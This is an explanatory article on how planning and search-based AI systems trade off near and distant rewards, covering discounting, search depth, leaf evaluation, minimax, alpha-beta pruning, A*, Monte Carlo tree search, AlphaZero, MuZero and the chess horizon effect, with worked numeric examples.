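# Short-sighted and far-sighted optimisation in planning and search-based AI systems

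## What makes a planner short-sighted or far-sighted?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by predicting its likely effects. Chess programs, route finders and many robot controllers do this. An action's early and late effects can conflict. For example, a chess move that wins a pawn may lose the game twenty moves later. A planner is short-sighted, or myopic, when it chooses by immediate or near-term reward only. It is far-sighted when distant outcomes count enough to change its choice. Several parts of a system affect how far-sighted it is, and a system can be short-sighted in one part and far-sighted in another.

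The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. An action takes the agent from one state to the next, and each action brings a reward, a number that designers use to specify the task. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To plan, the agent also needs an environment model, meaning rules or learned predictions of what each action leads to. The rules of chess supply most of this model for a chess program, while a robot usually has to estimate its model from data.

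The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually weighted less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A planner with a discount factor γ of 0 counts only the next reward, which is the extreme case of myopia, while one with γ = 1 counts a reward the same whenever it arrives. A value function gives the expected return from each state, either under a given policy or under the best one. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, so a planner can work out a distant consequence one step at a time.

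### A choice between 4 and 10

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 4 on the first move and nothing afterwards, so its return is 4. The right path gives nothing for three moves and then a reward of 10 on the fourth, so its return is 10γ³, where γ is the discount factor. The right path has the higher return when 10γ³ exceeds 4, which happens when γ is above about 0.74. At γ = 0.9, its return is 7.29. At γ = 0.5, its return is only 1.25, so the agent goes left.

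That calculation assumes the planner looks far enough ahead to reach the 10. Many planners search, meaning they use the environment model to simulate possible sequences of moves. The search depth is how many moves ahead they simulate. With a search depth of two, the planner adds up two zeros on the right-hand path, compares the total with 4, and goes left whatever γ is, even at γ = 1.

A two-move search can still choose correctly if it uses a leaf evaluation, which estimates the value of the position where the search stops. Two moves down the right-hand path, the next move earns nothing and the one after it earns 10, so the correct value there is 10γ, or 9 when γ is 0.9. The search multiplies this by γ² for the two moves already made and gets 7.29, the same value a depth-four search would find. Passing a later value back to an earlier position in this way is called a backup, and larger searches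 repeat it over many branching paths. The estimate need not be exact, since at γ = 0.9 any leaf value above about 4.94 sends the agent right. With a perfect value function, searching one move ahead is enough.

So the same short-sighted choice can come from four different faults:

| What the planner works with | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward, γ = 0.9, depth four | 4 | 7.29 | right |
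| Reward omits the 10, γ = 0.9, depth four | 4 | 0 | left |
| Correct reward, γ = 0.5, depth four | 4 | 1.25 | left |
| γ = 0.9, depth two, no leaf evaluation | 4 | 0 | left |
| γ = 0.9, depth two, leaf value wrongly put at 3 | 4 | 2.43 | left |
| γ = 0.9, depth two, correct leaf value of 9 | 4 | 7.29 | right |

The right fix for short-sightedness depends on its cause. If the designer left the distant outcome out of the reward, a deeper search will still give the wrong answer, because it cannot find a payoff that the reward does not include. If the discount factor γ is too low, the planner is correctly maximising an objective that gives the future little weight.

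Heavy discounting can also remove the benefit of a better-designed objective. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents on tasks where it helps to gather several observations before acting. One agent maximised only reward, while the other also gave weight to information. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and on a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs), because discounting had reduced the value of the later observations. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task.

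Shallow search does the most damage when rewards are rare. In the 4-or-10 example, the depth-two search can at least find the 4. Many tasks give a reward only for reaching a goal, and *VPFlow* (2026) points out that the reward then can't rank candidate paths that don't reach the goal within the planning horizon. The planner has only the leaf evaluation to choose between them.

It is easy to mistake a bad leaf evaluation for an inability to predict far enough. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a case of this in a simple simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner used a learned model to imagine 25 steps ahead and scored each imagined end state by its distance from the goal in the model's internal coordinates. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. The model's predictions were still good at 75 steps. The failures came from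 the score, which stopped rising with true distance at about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so a move away from a distant goal could look like progress. When Singh replaced the score with a learned estimate of how many steps remained, keeping the same model and 25-step limit, success on the distant goals rose to 98%.

The result comes from one toy environment, with 50 trials per condition. On a second trained model, the learned estimate reached 34%, compared with 70% for a cruder score based on position. Singh attributes the difference to that model's less accurate predictions, which produced imagined states unlike those the estimate was trained on. The experiment still isolates the effect of the leaf evaluation, since nothing else in the planner changed.

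### How far a discount factor reaches

Discounting has no fixed cutoff, but two formulas convert γ into a number of steps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough count of the future steps that matter. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 on every step forever has the same return as a reward of 1 on each of 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps it takes for a reward's weight to fall to one half.

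| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Return of the right path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 | 7.29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | 9.70 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 9.97 |

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets discounting by γ more physically, as equivalent to a process that has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, such as a robot that may break down. At γ = 0.9, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of failing at each step and lasts ten steps on average. Its chance of surviving the three extra steps to the reward of 10 is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the expected payoff is again 7.29.

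The effective horizon is not a cut-off. For the values in the table, between 35% and 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a more general definition that makes the choice of threshold explicit: the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight, which is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. Setting ε to 0.5 gives the half-life, and 0.05 gives the 95% column. (The phrase also has an unrelated use: in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) it stands for a quantity that governs how many samples a learner needs to solve a task.)

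Whether a distant reward changes a decision depends on the reward's size as well as the effective horizon. If the right path gave a reward of 100 instead of 10, the planner would choose it at any γ above about 0.34, and at that threshold the effective horizon is only about one and a half steps.

As γ rises, an agent can switch from an immediate payoff to a later one and then back again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch has a return of 50γ − 50γ², which beats 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily for the right branch to win. Above it, the later loss cancels most of the gain. An observer who saw only that the agent took the 10 could not tell whether it was very short-sighted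 or very far-sighted.

### Scoring, computing and training

The word "horizon" can refer to three different spans of time. The evaluation horizon is the span over which someone judges the system's performance. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner considers consequences, whether search depth or a discount factor sets the limit. The training objective is the quantity the learning process pushed the system to increase, and it may have its own horizon.

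Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is fixed by the problem definition, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the algorithm and can differ. Designers often choose a shorter planning horizon to save computation. Jiang and colleagues also note that tree-search planners usually convert γ into a search depth of 1/(1−γ), which replaces gradual discounting with a hard cutoff. The cutoff can change which path the planner chooses. At γ = 0.74 the right path is worth 4.05 and narrowly wins, but 1/(1−γ) is about 3.8, and a search that rounds this down to three moves ends just before the reward of 10.

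All three spans can differ in the 4-or-10 example. Suppose the system's owner adds up undiscounted reward over ten moves, so the right path scores 10 and the left path 4. The planner searches two moves deep with γ = 0.9 and takes its leaf values from a network. If the network learned those values with γ = 0.4, it values the position two moves down the right path at 4 instead of 9. The search discounts this to 3.24, so the agent goes left. Checking only the scoring rule and the planner's discount factor would not reveal the problem.

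Training on an objective that stops too soon can cause an arbitrarily large loss. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this with a chain of states in which a greedy action is optimal if training counts only the first H steps of reward. Just after those steps, the greedy action leads to a penalty of M, for a total return of (H+1) − M, and M can be any size. This constructed worst case does not show how often real tasks have this structure, but it rules out any general guarantee that a policy trained on a shortened objective will do tolerably well on the full one.

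A learned value function is the usual way to train for a long horizon while computing over a short one. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, trains on short imagined sequences and uses a value function to estimate the rewards beyond them. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced Dreamer, reports that performance was much less sensitive to the length of these sequences with value estimates than without them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes Dreamer as background planning. The imagined sequences improve the policy during training, and the policy then picks actions directly. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used receding-horizon planning instead. It planned several steps ahead, took only the first step, and then planned again.

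The mismatch was far larger in OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A game takes about 45 minutes and 20,000 moves. OpenAI (2018) reported that the networks used no search, so their search depth was zero. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) reports that, during training, the learning signal passed back through the networks' memory for only 16 time steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. Yet the training objective used γ = 1 − 1/6300, which gives an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 14 minutes.

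The networks' play matched the long objective better than the short window. OpenAI observed them giving up short-term gold to gain control of the map. Raiman and colleagues also trained small additional networks to predict events, such as the destruction of a tower, from the playing networks' internal memory, and they report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Successful prediction shows that the memory held information about future events, but it is weaker evidence of a plan, because a strong attacking position also makes a tower's fall predictable.

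Training on distant goals can also make a system worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, used recorded behaviour to train policies to reach a given goal, and varied how far away the training goals were. At test time, a perfect planner split each task into nearby subgoals at a fixed distance, so only the training differed, not the task or the planning horizon. Policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching these subgoals as the training goals moved further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. Some mixtures of near and far training goals preserved good performance, so the outcome did not depend on distance alone.

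Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to how little information a distant goal gives about the next action. A robot that has to put three objects in their places can do so in six orders, all ending in the same arrangement. A picture of that arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first, so a policy trained mostly on such pictures learns to mostly ignore the goal.

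## How does a search choose a path of many steps?

A search can rarely compare whole paths one at a time, because there are too many. With ten possible moves at every turn, there are a million paths of six moves. Most planners instead work backwards from the positions where the search stops (the leaves of the search tree) to the starting position (its root). A position is worth the best outcome the planner can reach from it, so the search can use the values of the leaves to calculate the values of the positions just before them, and continue back to the root. The planner then makes the first move with the highest value.

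### Backing up values

For a single agent, the rule for one backward step is the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum Σ is over all possible next states. The planner averages over the possible outcomes of each action, then takes the maximum over the actions.

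In the 4-or-10 example with γ = 0.9, successive backups from the end of the right path give 10, 9, 8.1 and finally 7.29, which is more than the 4 on the left, so the agent goes right. If the third move on the right path works only half the time and otherwise ends the run with nothing, the position before that move is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0), or 4.5. Two more backups reduce this to about 3.65, which is less than 4, so the risk on the third move makes the agent go left on its first.

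Backing up every branch takes a lot of computation. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, describe an earlier result by Kearns and colleagues on planners that sample possible outcomes from a model. Such a planner can find a nearly optimal action with a tree whose size does not depend on the number of states. The required depth grows with the effective horizon times a logarithm that depends on the acceptable error. At γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the depth is about 46 levels and the width is about 100 samples per action, up to constant factors. No computer could build such a tree, so practical planners need ways to leave most of it out.

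### When an opponent moves in between

In a two-player game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the opponent chooses every second move. The backup then alternates between two rules, which together make up minimax:

V(s) = max of V(s′) over the legal moves, on the planner's turn

V(s) = min of V(s′) over the legal moves, on the opponent's turn

Suppose White can capture a pawn with a knight or play a quiet move. Chess players usually count a knight as worth three pawns. The table gives White's material balance, in pawns, after each of two possible replies by Black.

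| White's move | Balance at once | After Black's best reply | After Black's other reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes pawn | +1 | −2 (Black takes the knight) | +1 (Black ignores it) | −2 |
| Quiet move | 0 | 0 (Black defends) | +1 (Black loses a pawn) | 0 |

A one-move search picks the capture because it scores +1 and the quiet move scores 0. A two-move search scores each move by the minimum over Black's replies. The capture then scores −2 and the quiet move 0, so the search plays the quiet move.

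Taking the minimum assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White by White's own scoring. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes this as a kind of self-play, since the planner works out the opponent's moves with the same procedure as its own. If the leaf values are correct, White is guaranteed at least the minimax value, and a weaker reply from Black can only help White. But the leaf values may be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

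### What alpha-beta pruning skips

Minimax examines many moves that cannot change its choice. Suppose the search looks at the quiet move first and finds that it is worth 0. It then looks at the capture and finds that Black can take the knight, for a balance of −2. The search can skip Black's other replies, because they cannot raise the value of the capture above −2 and White already has a move worth 0.

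Alpha-beta pruning applies this argument throughout the tree. It keeps two numbers: alpha, the value the planner can already guarantee, and beta, the value the opponent can already stop the planner from exceeding. When alpha reaches or passes beta, the search skips the rest of that branch. It still finds the same value at the root as full minimax.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the search had started with the capture, it would have had to examine all four leaves of the small tree instead of three. In the worst case alpha-beta skips nothing, and a tree with w moves per position and a depth of d costs the full w^d leaves. With the best move first at every position, the number of leaves falls to

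w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 leaves instead of a million.

The exponent is halved because the search needs two proofs, and in each the number of branches multiplies only on every other turn. To prove that White can get at least 0, the search needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must check all of Black's replies. To prove that White can't get more than 0, it must check all of White's moves but needs only one strong reply to each. A program that can examine a million leaves therefore reaches a depth of about eleven instead of six.

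A program cannot identify the best move before it searches, but it can get close to the ideal order by searching to depth one, then two, then three, and using the best moves from each search to order the next. This is called iterative deepening. The shallow searches add little time because the work grows so quickly with depth. Plaat reports that strong programs try the best move first in more than 90% of positions.

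Chess programs also search some lines further than others. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish looked further after checks and less far after moves that seemed unpromising. These adjustments rest on rules of thumb, so they can make a program miss a good move, which alpha-beta pruning alone never does.

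### Cost already paid and cost to go

A route planner has no opponent, and it usually searches for the path to a known goal that minimises a total, such as distance or travel time. It can build its search tree outwards from the start by always extending the most promising place it has reached so far, and the route it finds depends on how "promising" is defined.

Greedy best-first search extends the place with the lowest estimated cost to go, written h. On a road map, h might be the straight-line distance to the destination. A* (pronounced "A star") ranks each place by a sum:

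f = g + h

where g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to that place. Suppose a driver can go through town P or town Q.

| Town | Road distance from start (g) | Straight line to goal (h) | f = g + h | Actual length of route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Greedy search goes through P because P is closer to the goal. It doesn't count the long road to P, and it returns a route of length 13. A* extends Q first because the estimated total length is 9 through Q and 12 through P, and it finds a route of length 10. It can then stop without exploring the road beyond P, because any route through P must be at least 12 long.

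That last step is valid only if h never overestimates. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) proved in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* that A* always finds a shortest path under this condition. They argued that some unexplored place on the best path always has an f no higher than that path's true length, so A* will extend it before accepting a longer route. If the estimate for Q were 10 instead of 5, its f would be 14, and A* would accept the route of length 13 through P without trying Q. An estimate of zero everywhere is safe but wasteful, because the search then spreads out in all directions.

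The method came out of a project to build a mobile robot called Shakey. According to Wikipedia's article on A*, Nilsson first proposed a greedy program for the robot's route planning, and Raphael suggested using the sum instead.

Greedy best-first search ranks states by h, the estimated cost of the remaining path to the goal, and ignores g, the cost of reaching the state. It is therefore not myopic in the usual sense of counting the next cost and neglecting later ones. A* counts both g and h. In a game-playing search, g corresponds to the rewards along the simulated path and h to the leaf evaluation.

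### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta works well when a quick leaf evaluation is roughly right. In chess, counting pieces goes a long way. Researchers found no comparable shortcut for the board game Go, which also has about 200 moves per position, compared with about 35 in chess. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no hand-made evaluation and does not try every move equally. It grows its tree one position at a time, over many simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

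1. Selection: starting at the root, follow the most promising move at each position until the path leaves the existing tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: estimate the value of the new position. In the original method, the program plays random moves to the end of the game and records who won.
4. Backup: pass the result back along the path, and update the visit count and average result of every move on it.

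Selection has to balance two needs. The search should spend its time on moves that have done well, but a good move may have had an unlucky start. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated each position as a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown payouts, and adapted a rule from the mathematics of that problem. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the move with the highest score:

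Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result of move a from position s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a from s, and C sets how much it explores. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a search has two moves to choose from, with C = 1. It tries each once, and the first wins while the second loses. The scores are now 1.83 and 0.83, so the search tries the first move again. If that move keeps winning, its score falls as its visits add up, while the second move's score rises. After ten simulations, the first move has nine wins in nine tries and a score of 1.51, while the second has one loss and a score of 1.52. The eleventh simulation therefore tries the second move again.

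Kocsis and Szepesvári write the backup as a recursion in which each position returns the next reward plus γ times the value returned from the position after it. This resembles a Bellman backup, except that it averages the results instead of taking the maximum. In the example, the average at the root after ten simulations is 0.9, although the better move has won every time. The gap closes as the search continues, because a shrinking share of simulations goes to the inferior move. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing the wrong first move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

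In artificial two-player games with random payoffs, UCT found the correct move after a number of simulations that grew roughly as w^(d/2), about the same as alpha-beta. Choosing moves uniformly at random during the simulations left a substantial error rate.

However, the slot-machine rule may not be ideal for planning. It limits the total loss over all tries, which matters to a gambler who pays for each one. A planner's tries are simulated, so a bad one uses only computing time, and the planner needs only its final choice to be good. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best option for an agent deciding on its next move.

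### How AlphaZero searches and learns

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, replaces the random games with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a single number that estimates the final result. The number serves as the leaf evaluation. The probabilities, called priors, guide the selection step through a rule known as PUCT, in which the P stands for "predictive". In its simplest form, the search selects the move with the highest value of

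Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P(s, a) is the prior for move a and c is a constant. A move that the network favours gets a large bonus at first, and the bonus shrinks as the search tries the move. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero uses the same combination of network and search, as Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains.

A low prior can keep a good move out of the search. Suppose c is 1.25, values run from 0 to 1, untried moves start at 0, and the network gives one move a prior of 99% and another 1%. If the first move has an average value of 0.5, the second will not get a visit until after about 1,800 simulations, more than twice the 800 that AlphaZero used per move in training. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the root during training so that the search would still try such moves.

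After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits in matches, while in training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. The visit count is more reliable than a move's average result, which can be high by luck when it comes from only a few simulations.

The visit counts also serve as training data. For every position in a game against itself, AlphaZero stores the share of simulations that went to each move, π, and later the result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

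(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the network's value estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities p towards the search's choices.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a prior of 10%, but the search finds that it works and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it. Training then pushes the prior towards that share, 75%. In similar positions, the next search will consider the sacrifice from the start and have more simulations left for the moves that follow. The value estimate improves in the same cycle. Its training target is the result of the whole game, with no discounting, so it can reflect outcomes far beyond the end of any simulated path.

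The network's guidance matters because selective search can fail badly without it. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of moves in which the agent can stop at any point. In a chain of 20 moves, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one move later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but going all the way gives 1. The average rewards at the start of the chain favour stopping, so both AlphaZero's rule and UCT spend nearly all their simulations on early exits. With equal priors, no value estimates and typical settings, the paper's formula for AlphaZero's rule gives more than 10⁷⁷ simulations before the search first reaches the best reward. An exhaustive search of the roughly one million paths in a tree of that depth would find it easily.

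This is a worst case, built so that every step towards the best outcome looks like a mistake. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such results do not explain why UCT succeeds in games like Go with a limited number of simulations. But Orseau and Munos's chain shows that a search can miss a distant payoff even with ample computing time, if nearer rewards determine which paths it explores.

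### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on the exact rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model to replace those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions MuZero uses. The first turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

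Training only requires MuZero's hidden state to yield accurate predictions of rewards, values and the search's choices, so the state can leave out anything about the board or screen that doesn't affect those predictions. MuZero uses the rules only to find the legal moves at the root. Inside the tree, the search can continue past the end of a game, so the network has to learn that the value no longer changes there.

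MuZero also plays Atari video games, where points arrive throughout the game instead of only at the end. Its backup therefore adds up discounted rewards along the simulated path and then the leaf value:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1) rₙ + γⁿ v

Here r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards on the n moves from a given position to the leaf, and v is the network's value for the leaf. Schrittwieser and colleagues set γ to 1 for board games and to 0.997 for Atari, where the effective horizon is therefore about 333 moves.

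The Atari search itself covers much less. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, and each adds one position to the tree, so no path can be longer than 50 moves, and most are far shorter. Even at 50 moves, the leaf value keeps 86% of its weight. Most of MuZero's information about the distant future therefore comes from the value estimate, which is trained on the rewards of the next several moves plus the value found by a later search. Because each estimate is trained partly on a later one, information about distant rewards spreads back to earlier positions.

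### Planning many steps and taking one

After each search, AlphaZero and MuZero play a single move, observe the result, and start a new search from the new position. This is receding-horizon planning, which PlaNet also used.

The later steps still matter because they determine the value of the first one, but the planner can wait to choose its second move until it sees the reply. In the chess example, White plays the quiet move on the assumption that Black will defend. If Black blunders instead, White should take the pawn and abandon the planned line. Preparing an answer to every possible reply in advance would mean searching many positions that never arise.

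Leaving later moves undecided until they come up also limits the damage from a faulty model. MuZero's prediction for the tenth move ahead depends on nine earlier predictions, and an error in any of them can spoil it. When MuZero searches again, it builds its hidden state from what it has actually observed. The search also examines the later moves in a plan least thoroughly, because its simulations are split among more branches at greater depth. Searching again for each decision takes more computing time. A half-hour Atari game with one decision every four frames has 27,000 decisions, or 1.35 million simulations at 50 per decision.

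Each new search also looks one step further into the future than the last, so it can change the plan. Suppose an agent searches two moves deep, with no discounting and no leaf evaluation. It can take a reward of 1 now and stop, or move on to a place where it can take 2. It moves on, intending to take the 2. A new search from there finds that it can get 5 by moving on once more, so the agent moves on again. Replanning helps in this case, but if every new position offers a slightly larger reward one move later, the agent will keep moving on and never collect anything, whereas an agent that carried out its first two-move plan would have the 2.

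## What goes wrong when a search stops too early?

A program that searches to a fixed depth can choose moves that delay a coming loss until after the search stops, so its calculation leaves the loss out. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the horizon effect and argued that the chess programs of his day could not be extended to master strength.

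### Why delay looks like rescue

Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a three-ply search. A black pawn attacks White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black can then advance a second pawn and trap it. White can get at most one pawn for the bishop, which is worth about three, so White will end up two pawns down.

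If White retreats at once, the three plies are the retreat, Black's pawn advance and any White move. The program then checks for captures, finds that White loses the bishop, and scores the line at −2.

White can also push a different pawn first, attacking a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays about level, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop on the third ply, and the search stops. Black's next move traps the bishop, but the final check leaves it out because it isn't a capture.

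| White's plan | Score after three plies (in pawns) | What actually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop at once | −2 | −2 |
| Give up a pawn, then retreat | −1 | −3 |

The program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still under attack, so the program searches again and postpones the loss again, this time by giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

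Discounting plays no part in this mistake, which comes entirely from the cutoff after the third ply.

Hiding a loss from a deeper search takes more delaying moves, but each sacrifice and its capture use up two plies. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, shows a position in which White's bishop pins Black's queen to the king along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn, but the bishop takes the pawn and renews the pin. Four such pawns fill an eight-ply search. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so the program calculates that it has saved the queen for only four pawns, but it then loses the queen as well.

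The sacrifices could keep a program from winning. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a test position from 1983 in which Black could win easily by giving up a doomed rook and relying on the pawns. Many programs of the time instead let White's bishop take four pawns, one after another, to keep the rook a little longer, and the game ended in a draw.

Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain too early. In one example, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, and a three-ply search can find that gain. A slower bishop manoeuvre would let the pawn promote without allowing that exchange, but the promotion comes too late for the search to reach. The program therefore takes the knight and is left with a much harder win.

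### Searching further where it matters

The standard remedy is quiescence search. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program keeps examining captures, and sometimes checks and promotions, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. In the earlier example of a knight taking a defended pawn, even a one-ply search with quiescence finds Black's recapture and scores the move at −2 instead of +1.

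Quiescence search has to leave out most moves, or it would grow as fast as the main search. The program in Berliner's bishop example already had one, but the search failed because the trapping move was a quiet pawn advance. Marsland found the methods of 1991 especially weak at handling forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate.

Berliner tried to remove the boundary by using the same rules for the main search and the quiescence search. His program, CAPS-II, examined only a few moves per position and regularly reached ten plies, while the best programs of the time reached five. It solved many deep tactical problems but missed some simpler ones that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it did not play complete games well.

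Extensions add depth only to particular lines. Hyatt (2006), in *Re: What is horizon effect?*, explains the case for extending checks. Suppose the opponent has trapped the program's queen. The program can keep giving check, and the opponent has to respond each time, until the depth runs out with the queen still on the board. If each check adds a ply to the search, the program can't use up its depth so easily.

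A singular extension searches a move more deeply when it is much better than every alternative. Such moves are often forced replies, and misjudging one changes the value of the whole line. The program has to search the alternatives, usually to a reduced depth, to find out whether a move is singular. The extra time seems worthwhile, as the developers of the chess engine Stockfish put the gain at about 60 points on the Elo rating scale, according to a code change reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018). That gain would give a program about 58.5% of the points against an otherwise equal opponent.

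Engines make time for this extra depth by searching other lines less. Null-move pruning lets one side pass and then searches the position two or three plies less deeply than usual. If that side still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program skips the branch. With 35 moves per position and ideal move ordering, each extra ply multiplies alpha-beta's work by about six, so a search three plies shallower takes roughly 1/200 of the work. The shortcut relies on having a move being better than passing. This fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse. Zugzwang is common in endgames, so programs usually switch null-move pruning off when a player has only a king and pawns.

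Late move reductions save time in a similar way. The program searches the first few moves in its ordering to full depth and the later ones to a smaller depth. If a late move scores unexpectedly well, the program searches it again to full depth. But a quiet move whose benefit appears only after many plies may never score well enough in the reduced search to trigger the full one. An engine's reported depth is therefore only nominal, since the engine searches some lines well beyond that depth and others to a much smaller depth.

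Programmers have disagreed about whether this selectivity is better than speed. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes a 1998 exchange in which Robert Hyatt suggested that there was little to do except make programs faster. Amir Ban replied that exposure to horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than search depth did. Neither thought that programmers could eliminate the effect.

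### When an average hides the refutation

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth limit, but it decides where to search by averaging results, and an average can hide a single strong reply. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, of which 29 lose for the opponent and one wins. If the search counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and samples the replies equally, the move averages 0.93, but its minimax value is −1 because the opponent can choose the winning reply.

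A rule such as UCT shifts simulations towards the winning reply once that reply starts to do well. But suppose the reply wins only if the opponent follows it with two more exact moves, each also one choice in 30. Random play would find all three moves about once in 27,000 tries, and until the search finds them, the winning reply looks no better than the others.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, looked for search traps in chess. They defined a search trap as the position after a bad move, when the opponent can force a win. The trap's level is the number of plies the win takes, so a minimax search one ply deeper than the level will always detect it. They examined the positions reached after 47 plies in 200 grandmaster games. In about 12% of these positions, the player to move could fall into a trap of level five or less.

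They then gave UCT the same number of positions to examine as minimax needed to identify a trap. The table shows UCT's estimates on one board for each level, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The correct value for every losing move is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
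| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

In level-five and level-seven traps, UCT could barely distinguish a move into a forced loss from the move it preferred, possibly because it had rarely tried the losing move. To test this, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and gave UCT up to ten times minimax's effort. UCT then solved the level-three trap, but its estimate at level five stayed above −0.15, and at level seven it found the win in only some runs.

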